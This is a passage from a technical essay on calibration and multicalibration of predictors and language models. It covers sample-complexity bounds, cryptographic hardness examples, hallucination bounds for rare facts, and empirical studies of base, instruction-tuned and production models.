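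| Share of the group | Examples | Smallest error they reveal | Largest error allowed when α + ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 billion | 0.00001 | 0.32 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 0.0003 | any |
| 1 in a billion | 10,000 | 0.01 | any |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 | 0.32 | any |

Anyone who collected the 10,000 examples of the one-in-a-billion group could measure its outcome rate to within about 0.01, but correcting an error of 0.1 there would lower the average squared loss by only 0.00000000001. For most rare groups, then, the data are enough to detect such an error, but correcting it would barely lower the average loss that training minimizes.

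This count assumes that someone has named the group in advance. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a learner that must be calibrated on many groups at once needs about 1/ε³ examples to reach a total error of ε, compared with 1/ε² for plain calibration. Plain calibration needs fewer examples because a learner can estimate the overall outcome rate and predict it for everyone. With a small fixed number of groups, 1/ε² examples are also enough for multicalibration, because the learner can estimate one rate for each combination of group memberships.

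The proof that 1/ε³ examples can be necessary uses about 1/ε different inputs, arranged so that the true rate rises from each one to the next. A small, carefully chosen family of groups forces any multicalibrated predictor to be nearly correct at every input. Estimating the rate at one input to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, so estimating it at all of them takes about 1/ε³. This lower bound applies to every learner, including one that minimizes log loss, though natural data may be easier than this worst case. The earliest multicalibration algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷ examples on the same scale. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 trillion examples, compared with a million for the lower bound.

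An error of δ on a group with share p adds only pδ to the total error, so controlling rare groups requires a very small ε. To exclude errors of 0.1 on groups of one in a million, ε must be 0.0000001, which takes about 10²¹ examples. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, give an algorithm whose tolerance shrinks with the group. It allows each group a contribution of up to ε√p at each range of predicted values, and needs about 1/ε⁴ examples. Dividing by p gives an error within the group of about ε/√p, which depends on p in the same way as the bound for loss minimizers. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the differences between the two error measures, the examples needed for an error of 0.1 are:

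| Share of the group | One group named in advance | Tolerance ε√p | Same tolerance ε for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| 1 in a million | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10²¹ |

When the class of groups is too large to list, its *VC dimension* d measures its richness. d is the largest number of inputs that the class can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that a learner that can go through the whole class needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples. A practical learner can't, so it uses a training routine to find the group that best fits some weighted data. This learner needs about d/ε³ examples, and over a wide range of d, no learner that makes a reasonable number of calls to such a routine can do better. If d is a million and ε = 0.01, the practical learner needs about a trillion examples,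 compared with about ten billion for the learner that can go through the whole class.

### Groups that no feasible computation can find

More data doesn't help if recognizing the group is infeasible. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a constant prediction of 0.5 passes every efficient test, and we can make it concrete with encryption. Suppose each input is a public encryption key and one bit encrypted with it, with a new key for every input. The outcome occurs with probability 0.9 if the bit is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0. The two bit values are equally common, and nobody can guess an encrypted bit noticeably better than chance without the matching secret key.

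A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every input is then off by 0.4 everywhere, but it passes every auditor of limited size. Let s(x) be +1 if the hidden bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The error that an auditor c detects is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x)\,(f^*(x)-0.5)\bigr] = 0.4\;\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,s(x)\,].$$

If this were noticeably different from zero, the auditor could guess the hidden bits better than chance, which would break the encryption. The prediction doesn't help the auditor, because it is always 0.5. Training examples don't help either, since anyone can produce them by encrypting a random bit and drawing an outcome with the right probability. The predictor has a log loss of 0.693 nats and the ground truth has 0.325, but no feasible model can close this gap.

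If all inputs instead share a single key, the secret key is one fixed string of perhaps a few thousand bits, and a moderately large network could contain it and decrypt every input. The true loss minimizer among such networks would predict 0.9 and 0.1. But no efficient training method could find it without breaking the encryption, so a trained network would still output 0.5. In the theorem on network size, the training shortfall ε would be 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 in squared loss, and the tolerance would be at least √0.16 = 0.4, which is exactly the error that an auditor with the secret key would detect.

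Even without encryption, finding an error can be infeasible, because estimating a model's multicalibration error can be NP-hard. A regulator measuring this error must consider auditors that mark each predicted value as too high or too low, in any combination. For a model with m possible outputs, the method in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* runs the training routine once for each of the $2^m$ combinations, which is about a million runs for 20 outputs and 10³⁰ for 100. For some classes, training a new multicalibrated model is easier than measuring the error of an existing one. Failing to find an error is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

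### Text that is easy to check and hard to continue

Cao and Vempala construct a similarly difficult case for language models. Their documents all have the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where m is the product of two large random primes. A program that doesn't have to write from left to right can easily produce such documents by picking two primes, multiplying them and then filling in the sentence. A language model must write m first and then find its factors, which cryptographers assume is infeasible for large numbers.

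If the documents stated the factors before the product, a language model could easily predict the product by multiplying them. But m comes first, and it determines p₁, so the correct next digit of p₁ has a true probability of 1. A model that can't factor m can do little better than give each digit a probability of about 0.1 in most positions. Each digit occurs about a tenth of the time, so the model can be calibrated even though its probability for the correct digit is too low by 0.9. This error adds about 2.3 nats of log loss per digit, or roughly 230 nats for a 100-digit factor.

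A simple program can detect this failure, unlike an error on encrypted bits, by multiplying the two factors the model has written and comparing the product with m. Cao and Vempala show that, for large enough numbers, the output of any ordinary language model has a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the real documents, where the maximum is 1. This is consistent with their theorem on windows of k tokens, because that theorem allows the network enough time to try every possible factor.

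Kalai and colleagues list computational hardness as one cause of false answers, for example when a model is asked to decrypt a message. In their example, "I don't know" is a valid reply, so a model can avoid the error without solving the problem. But in Cao and Vempala's documents, the correct factors always follow the number, so a model that refuses to answer is also easy to distinguish from the source.

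### Contexts that never occur in training

The expected loss doesn't depend on what a model does in contexts with probability zero, as the example with the symbol # showed. For p = 0, the bounds on the error are infinite.

A context can be missing from the training set without having probability zero. Almost every long passage is new, but the source might have produced it, and the guarantees apply to the larger groups it belongs to, such as English letters or Python programs. If the source could never produce a context, the ground truth is undefined because no distribution of real continuations exists. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", which has no factual completion. They add that a model is unlikely to continue by admitting ignorance if the training text contains no such retractions.

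This matters for proposals to use language models as general predictors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) discusses prompting a model with an unusual observation, such as the opening of a research paper dated several years in the future, and reading its continuation as a prediction of what would follow in the world.

Such prompts are useful because they are unusual, but the guarantees are weakest for unusual contexts. If such contexts make up a billionth of the training text, the Pinsker bound limits the average error to 0.1 only if the model's excess loss is below 0.00000000002 nats per token. Even a model that met this condition would give the probabilities of the training source. Before 2030, nearly every document dated 2035 is fiction, a forecast or a mistake, so a model with the correct $f^*$ would continue the prompt as one of these. To predict a real paper from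 2035, the model would have to depart from the text distribution in the right way, and minimizing log loss does not train it to do this.

### Facts that occur once

Log loss can determine the total probability a model gives to a set of rare statements without determining which of them receive it. Kalai and Vempala use this to explain some *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. They consider facts that no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday.

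They start from the *missing mass*, the probability that the next fact from the source is not in the training data. The Good–Turing method estimates this probability as the fraction of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. If a million examples include 200,000 such facts, about 20% of further facts from the same source will be new.

In their definition of calibration, statements with the same probability under the model form a set, and the model must give each set the same total probability as the source does. A model that only repeats its training data fails this test, because it gives all other statements a total probability of zero when the source gives them 20%. A calibrated model must therefore put roughly 20% of its probability on new statements. Since it can't tell which new statements are true and far more of them are false, nearly all of that probability goes to false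 ones. With a probability of at least 99%, this gives

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where M is the Good–Turing estimate and n is the number of training examples. For a million examples the last term is 0.007, and the term before it is tiny when there are vastly more possible falsehoods than facts.

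Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every conceivable statement the same probability meets it. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues adds prompts and the reply "I don't know", and weakens the requirement further by using a single threshold, one divided by the number of wrong answers. If A is the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above this threshold, the miscalibration is the difference between the model's total probability for A, $\hat p(A)$, and the source's, $p(A)$.

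Log loss pushes this one difference towards zero. Multiply the model's probability for every answer in A by s, and rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. The expected log loss changes by

$$-p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr),$$

whose slope at s = 1 is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. If the two totals differ, some small rescaling lowers the loss. The argument needs only a model class that can absorb a patch with a single parameter. The set A can also be common even if each fact in it is rare, so the limits on small groups don't prevent the correction.

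In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random. The *singleton rate* is the fraction of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

$$\text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \text{miscalibration},$$

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of examples. For birthdays, W is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, the lower bound for a calibrated model is about 18% when N is a hundred million but only 8% when N is a million. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20% in the first case, so the bound is nearly tight.

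A model can give these false answers even when its probabilities are correct. If the training data never mention someone's birthday, a probability of 1/365 for each date is reasonable, but a date drawn from that distribution is wrong 364 times out of 365. The error comes from stating a random draw as a fact, so even perfect multicalibration wouldn't remove it. Kalai and Vempala point out that later training can reduce hallucinations while making calibration worse.

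Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that, under much the same assumptions, any model that gives noticeable probability to statements outside its training data will probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still produces new statements. To avoid it, the model has to keep to statements from its training data or decline to answer.

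All these results assume that a model can't infer new facts from old ones. Das and Srivastava treat every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, and count a statement as true only if the source could produce it. By this standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces a true sentence that Wikipedia could never contain. Kalai and Vempala allow some unseen statements to be more likely than others, but note that their bound becomes useless if many people eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the relation's coefficients varied so much between models and datasets that they relied only on the qualitative relation. The singleton rate is therefore a reasonable guide to errors on facts such as obscure birthdays, but not to a model's overall error rate.

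### When an undetectable error matters

For the encrypted bits, an error that no feasible computation can detect does not, on average, harm anyone with limited computing power. A user who chooses an action from the input and the prediction of 0.5 is carrying out a feasible computation. By outcome indistinguishability, the user's expected loss is almost exactly what the prediction implies, and no other feasible rule would do noticeably better.

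But this defense doesn't apply to rare groups. An error on a one-in-a-million group has little effect on the average loss, but about 100 cases from the group are enough to detect an error of 0.1. A patient in the group gets a prediction with the full error, however rare the group is. The defense also doesn't apply to the factoring documents, because a user who multiplies the two numbers will see that the answer is wrong.

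Even for encrypted bits, the user may deal with someone who knows more. Suppose the user sells contracts for 0.5 that pay 1 if the outcome occurs. The user breaks even on randomly chosen inputs, but a buyer with the secret keys can buy only when the hidden bit is 1, and then gains 0.4 per contract on average. In effect, the user now faces a new population that contains only the hidden group, which was half of the original population. Multiaccuracy protects against such a change only if the auditors can approximate the new mix of inputs, and here they can't.

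The same loss can occur without an opponent. Real outcomes follow $f^*$, whether or not anyone can compute it. If the next thousand cases all come from the hidden group, the event will occur in about 900 of them. An insurer who had set aside money for 500 claims would lack the money for about 400 more.

A user may also know something that the context leaves out. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks a question about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. The model's probabilities may be correct on average over everyone who types that question and still be wrong for this user. No auditor that sees only the context could detect the problem. So an undetectable error is harmless only to users who have no more information or computing power than the auditors, and whose cases are a typical sample of the training population.

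### Generalization across contexts

The bounds for rare groups may be too pessimistic for real networks. A network uses the same weights in every context instead of learning a separate probability for each, so a correction for common contexts can also improve its predictions in rare ones.

The theory covers part of this effect. Suppose a thousand separate groups each make up a millionth of the data, the model makes the same error on all of them, and one simple rule identifies them all. Together they make up a thousandth of the data, so with α + ε = 0.0001 the error is at most 0.32. The bound for each group alone would allow any error. For example, a particular sum of two six-digit numbers may never have appeared in the training text, but sums as a group are common. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic facts, such as which of two numbers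 is larger.

Generalization helps less when a rare group is an exception to a common pattern. If a model applies the usual rule to a one-in-a-million exception, its average squared loss rises by at most 0.000001. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may mislead some models because it is unlikely to appear in the training data. Arbitrary facts leave even less room for generalization, since knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. A network that generalized from training examples to new encrypted bits would have broken the encryption.

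The strength of this objection depends on the context. It is convincing for arithmetic, grammar and other areas where one rule covers many cases, and for some contexts that never occur in training, generalization is the only reason to expect a sensible answer. But minimizing log loss doesn't select the right generalization. If two networks differ only in contexts that never occur, their expected losses are identical, and which one training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training method. A developer can find out which network is better in rare contexts by collecting outcomes from them. If a context never occurs, the training source has no outcomes to collect, so the developer must first decide what would count as a correct continuation.

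## What measurements on trained models show

The network-size theorem suggests that minimizing a proper loss often gives multicalibrated predictions. But researchers have developed correction algorithms because they expect ordinary training not to be enough. Until 2024, hardly anyone had checked which expectation is correct for real models.

### Small models and named groups

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) trained models in the ordinary way and then tried to correct them. They used five tabular datasets (income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical spending), two text datasets (online comments and product reviews) and two image datasets (faces and tissue slides). The models ranged from decision trees to networks with 90 million parameters.

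For each dataset they defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women in the income data or comments that mention Muslims. Their main measure was the error in the worst group, which they computed with *SmoothECE*, a version of expected calibration error that averages over neighboring predictions instead of sorting them into bins.

They compared the multicalibration algorithms of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and of Haghtalab and colleagues with simpler methods that ignore groups. One of these is *isotonic regression*, which fits a single increasing curve from old predictions to new ones. Some of the worst-group errors were:

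| Dataset and model | No correction | Hébert-Johnson | Haghtalab | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, small neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Medical survey, support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Medical survey, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

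On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually close to multicalibrated too. For small neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, multicalibration correction made no significant difference on the medical survey and improved the worst group's calibration by at most 0.01 on three other datasets. The mortgage data were an exception, with improvements of 0.03 to 0.07. Support vector machines and naive Bayes, which don't minimize log loss, improved much more, although isotonic regression often gave most of the same improvement.

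This only weakly supports the network theorem, because logistic regression did about as well as the neural networks. Most of the groups were simple attributes or pairs of attributes, and a logistic regression is already multiaccurate for the attributes among its inputs. Some of the remaining error may be due to chance, because the worst-group measure tends to select the noisiest group.

Both correction algorithms also need examples that the original model hasn't been trained on, which leaves less data for training it. On the medical survey, the Hébert-Johnson algorithm gave the same worst-group error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, for all six kinds of model. Its best setting apparently used all the data for correction and none to train the original model. The uncorrected neural network had an accuracy of 86.4%.

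The larger image and text models left more room for improvement. The Hébert-Johnson algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments, and for a vision transformer on tissue slides it cut the error from 0.07 to 0.02. But isotonic regression, which doesn't use the groups, did better than either multicalibration algorithm for DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Much of DistilBERT's error was probably miscalibration that all groups shared.

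Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between image classifiers and large language models to training practice. Developers of classifiers often keep training after the test loss has started to rise, while developers of large language models stop before it does.

### Corrections to production models

Meta has used multicalibration on a much larger scale, correcting hundreds of its production models with a method described in *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). The user chooses a set of features but doesn't have to define any groups. MCGrad then fits gradient-boosted decision trees that take these features and the model's current prediction as input, and adds their output to the logit. It repeats this with the new predictions until the log loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't lower this loss, MCGrad leaves the model unchanged.

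On six of the 11 public datasets that Tax and colleagues tried, stopping after one round more than doubled the remaining multicalibration error.

The original model on these datasets was a logistic regression. MCGrad lowered its multicalibration error by 56% on average over a large collection of automatically generated groups, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. MCGrad also lowered the average log loss. On the short lists of groups that Hansen and colleagues had defined, it reduced multicalibration error by 54% on average, although it never received the lists.

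The error measure, proposed by Guy and colleagues, compares the miscalibration in each group with the amount expected by chance. For a fixed miscalibration, it grows with the square root of the number of cases, so the same miscalibration would score about 17 times higher on the largest dataset (3.2 million records) than on the smallest (11,079). A high score is therefore strong evidence that an error exists, but the error itself may be small.

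The production results show what ordinary training leaves uncorrected in practice. Tax and colleagues applied MCGrad to models on one of Meta's training platforms in two separate periods:

| | First period (120 models) | Second period (65 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Median change in expected calibration error | −54% | −58% |
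| Change in log loss at the 90th percentile | +0.02% | +1.75% |

Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse. For most of them, engineers had made mistakes in setting up the data, such as drawing the training and test sets from different populations.

A 1.39% fall in log loss can represent a substantial prediction error. For a model with a log loss of 0.3 nats, the fall is about 0.004 nats. The patching lemma guarantees a reduction of this size from correcting an error of about 0.05 on every case, or about 0.14 on a tenth of the cases.

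These models had not been recalibrated before, so a simple correction that ignores groups might have achieved part of the gain. The comparison on a second platform, Looper, is stricter because the 27 models already used *Platt scaling*, which shifts and stretches all logits in the same way. MCGrad still performed significantly better on 24 of them in live tests.

Neither platform recorded calibration error by subgroup, but indirect evidence suggests that subgroup errors existed. On the same 24 Looper models, MCGrad improved the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends only on how the model ranks cases. Recalibrating all predictions with one increasing curve would leave that ranking unchanged, so MCGrad must have corrected some inputs differently from others with similar predictions.

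Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. Differences in measurement and dataset size could explain the disagreement. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the error on short lists of groups, and their tabular datasets had at most 200,000 records. Tax and colleagues measured the evidence for an error on many more groups, and some of their datasets had over a million records. A small error that the first method would miss can produce a high score under the second. MCGrad handles only yes-or-no outcomes, and Tax and colleagues didn't test it on text or images.

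### Calibration over the meaning of an answer

For a language model, the event of interest is often whether a whole answer is correct. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Its confidence in Paris is the total probability of these strings, so no single token's probability measures it.

Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration for such cases with a *collapsing function* B, which assigns every answer to a class. With a suitable B, all the strings that mean Paris form one class. Let $\pi_x(k)$ be the model's total probability for answers of class k to question x, and let $k^*$ be the class with the highest total. The model is *B-confidence-calibrated* if the reference answer y satisfies

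$$\Pr[\,B(x,y)=k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*)=v\,] = v$$

for every confidence v. When B groups answers by meaning, they call this *semantic calibration*. It requires, for example, that the model's most likely answer is correct on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

They prove that a model has this property exactly when it has local loss optimality for a certain set of patches. Each patch multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by a factor $e^{\tau}$ that depends only on the confidence $\pi_x(k^*)$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The log loss of the reference answer changes by exactly as much as the log loss of a yes-or-no prediction whose logit shifts by $\tau$, so the earlier lemma applies with "the top answer is correct" as the event. For example, if a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but correct on only 60% of them, the best patch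 lowers its confidence to 60% and reduces the log loss by an average of 0.023 nats per answer.

### Knowing the answer before writing it

A language model can't change the probability of a whole answer directly, because it writes one token at a time. To apply the patch, it must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g,$$

where g is the probability that the answer ends up in the top class if the model writes that token. It then rescales. Lowering the confidence in Paris from 70% to 60% takes $e^{\tau} = 0.643$, and the first token might change like this:

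| First token | Original probability | g | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| It's | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| Rome | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

After "It's", the same rule lowers the probability of continuing with Paris from 0.7 to 0.6, so the total is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60.

The network can make this correction only if it can compute g and its overall confidence before writing the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do the rest of the computation. They therefore predict that a *base model*, one that has only been pretrained, will be semantically calibrated when it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct answer.

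Only the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality has a full proof. The prediction also assumes that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues find this assumption plausible and cite the network-size theorem as partial support.

They also need the assumption to hold on each kind of question separately. The general bounds are too weak to ensure this for rare kinds, so calibration on those kinds depends on generalization, for example if the model forms confidence the same way for many kinds of question.

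### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level math
- TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models

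Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for math only, *chain of thought*, where the model writes out its reasoning first. The researchers drew 50 answers from the model for each question, using up to 10,000 questions per dataset. They grouped the answers to each question by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Another language model helped extract and compare the answers when simple text matching wasn't enough.

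Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Short answers and full sentences gave similar results, although many different sentences can express the same answer. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and more accurate base models were not better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with model size.

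The SmoothECE values for three Qwen3 models on competition math are typical of the direct answers and show how much the other settings can differ:

| Model and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
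| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error above 0.9 means that the model gives nearly the same answer every time and is almost always marked wrong. The format of the answers may cause some of this error, so the values for short answers from instruction-tuned models should be read with caution.

The results for base models also test multicalibration on a small scale. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model calibrated on each of several datasets is multicalibrated with the datasets as groups. For this, their theory also requires the model to recognize which dataset a question comes from, which is easy here because the datasets look very different and every prompt includes five examples. Calibration on these four datasets doesn't imply calibration on smaller groups within them, such as the geometry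 problems in one dataset.

The definition covers only the most likely answer. Calibrating the whole distribution over possible answers would require too many patches for a model to learn efficiently. The prediction also doesn't extend to questions where what counts as correct differs from the training text. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to find miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions.

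### Chain of thought

Reasoning before answering makes a model more capable because the model doesn't have to compute the answer at the start. For the same reason, it can't estimate at the first token how likely each final answer is, which makes the correction for miscalibration hard to carry out. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect such a model to be calibrated.

In the experiments, base models that used chain of thought on math problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always correct, but many samples ended in other answers. If the most common answer makes up 60% of the samples and is correct 95% of the time, raising its probability to 95% would lower the log loss by about 0.33 nats per solution. This is a large gain, but to achieve it the model would have to predict which answer its reasoning usually reaches.

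Nakkiran and colleagues measured how well models can predict their own answers before writing them out. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to make the model output its final answer to a GSM8K question immediately, without the surrounding sentence or reasoning. They then measured the KL divergence between these predictions and the model's actual distribution of answers. Models that predicted their own answers well also had low calibration error.

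The evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one model family and one dataset. The combinations with high divergence and high calibration error were the five that used chain of thought and the one in which the smallest model answered in full sentences. Chain of thought could produce much the same pattern by affecting both quantities in some other way.

### Why reinforcement learning falls outside the theorems

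All the guarantees assume that training minimizes a proper loss on real outcomes. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model generate answers and rewards the good ones. Suppose that, among questions the model can't tell apart, answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B the rest. If the model gives A with probability q and each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

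This reward is highest at q = 1, while log loss is lowest at q = 0.7. The reward has the same defect as absolute error, which also favors a forecast of certainty. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that rewarding only correctness worsens calibration, because it doesn't penalize confident wrong answers.

Many training methods penalize moving away from the original model, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the new distribution to the original one, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.4/\lambda}$. With λ = 0.2, a model that starts at the correct 70% ends at about 95%. A patch that moved the probability back to 70% would lower the log loss on real answers, but training no longer selects for such patches.

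The instruction-tuned models in the experiments were miscalibrated, which is consistent with this account. Most were overconfident, although with chain of thought they were underconfident on GSM8K. The theory gives no reason to expect these models to be calibrated, but it doesn't imply that they must be miscalibrated.

Comparing three related models helps separate the effect of the objective from the effect of instruction tuning in general. The first was the base model Mistral 7B. The second was the base model after *supervised fine-tuning*, which minimizes log loss on example answers. The third was the fine-tuned model after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

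DPO isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, since the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but like reinforcement learning, it doesn't minimize a proper loss on the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues accordingly blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in the conference version of their paper, whereas they blamed reinforcement learning in the earlier version. But the supervised model's results show that instruction tuning need not do the same damage when it keeps log loss as the objective.

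### Languages and topics

Some recent studies measure a language model's calibration on subgroups of its inputs. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compares calibration across languages. For Llama 3, the average expected calibration error was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Aya, a family of models designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

An overall figure could easily hide the gap for Llama 3. If 95% of questions were in English and the rest were split evenly among the other languages, the overall calibration error would be at most about 5.5%.

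A very small auditor can recognize a language, so this error isn't hard to identify. By the patching lemma, removing an error of 23.1% would lower the log loss for predicting whether an answer is correct by at least 0.1 nats per non-English answer. But non-English text may have been too small a share of the training data for this to change the average loss much. Later training may also have damaged calibration, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

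*Beyond the Final Layer* suggests that training mostly on English makes the last layer's confidence estimates unreliable in other languages. Estimates from intermediate layers were better calibrated in all the models tested. The networks therefore seem to have contained information that could reduce calibration error, although their final outputs didn't use it.

Languages are convenient groups to test because they are easy to label and supply plenty of questions. A group that makes up one in a million questions will most likely not appear in a test of 10,000. The groups in these studies were also either chosen in advance or, as with MCGrad, generated from a given list of features. None of the studies can rule out errors on groups that are rarer or that take more computation to recognize.

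Overestimates and underestimates can cancel even within a well-chosen group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) studies predictors that estimate whether a language model's response is correct. Among responses on the same topic, the estimates were too high for some and too low for others, and properties of the written reasoning helped distinguish the two.

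On all four datasets, correcting the estimates with these properties alone also gave a lower error by topic than ordinary recalibration, both on average and for the worst topic. The results were often comparable to those of a correction that used the topic labels. Similar errors thus occurred across many topics, and they could be identified from how a model reasoned about a question, without information about the question's subject.
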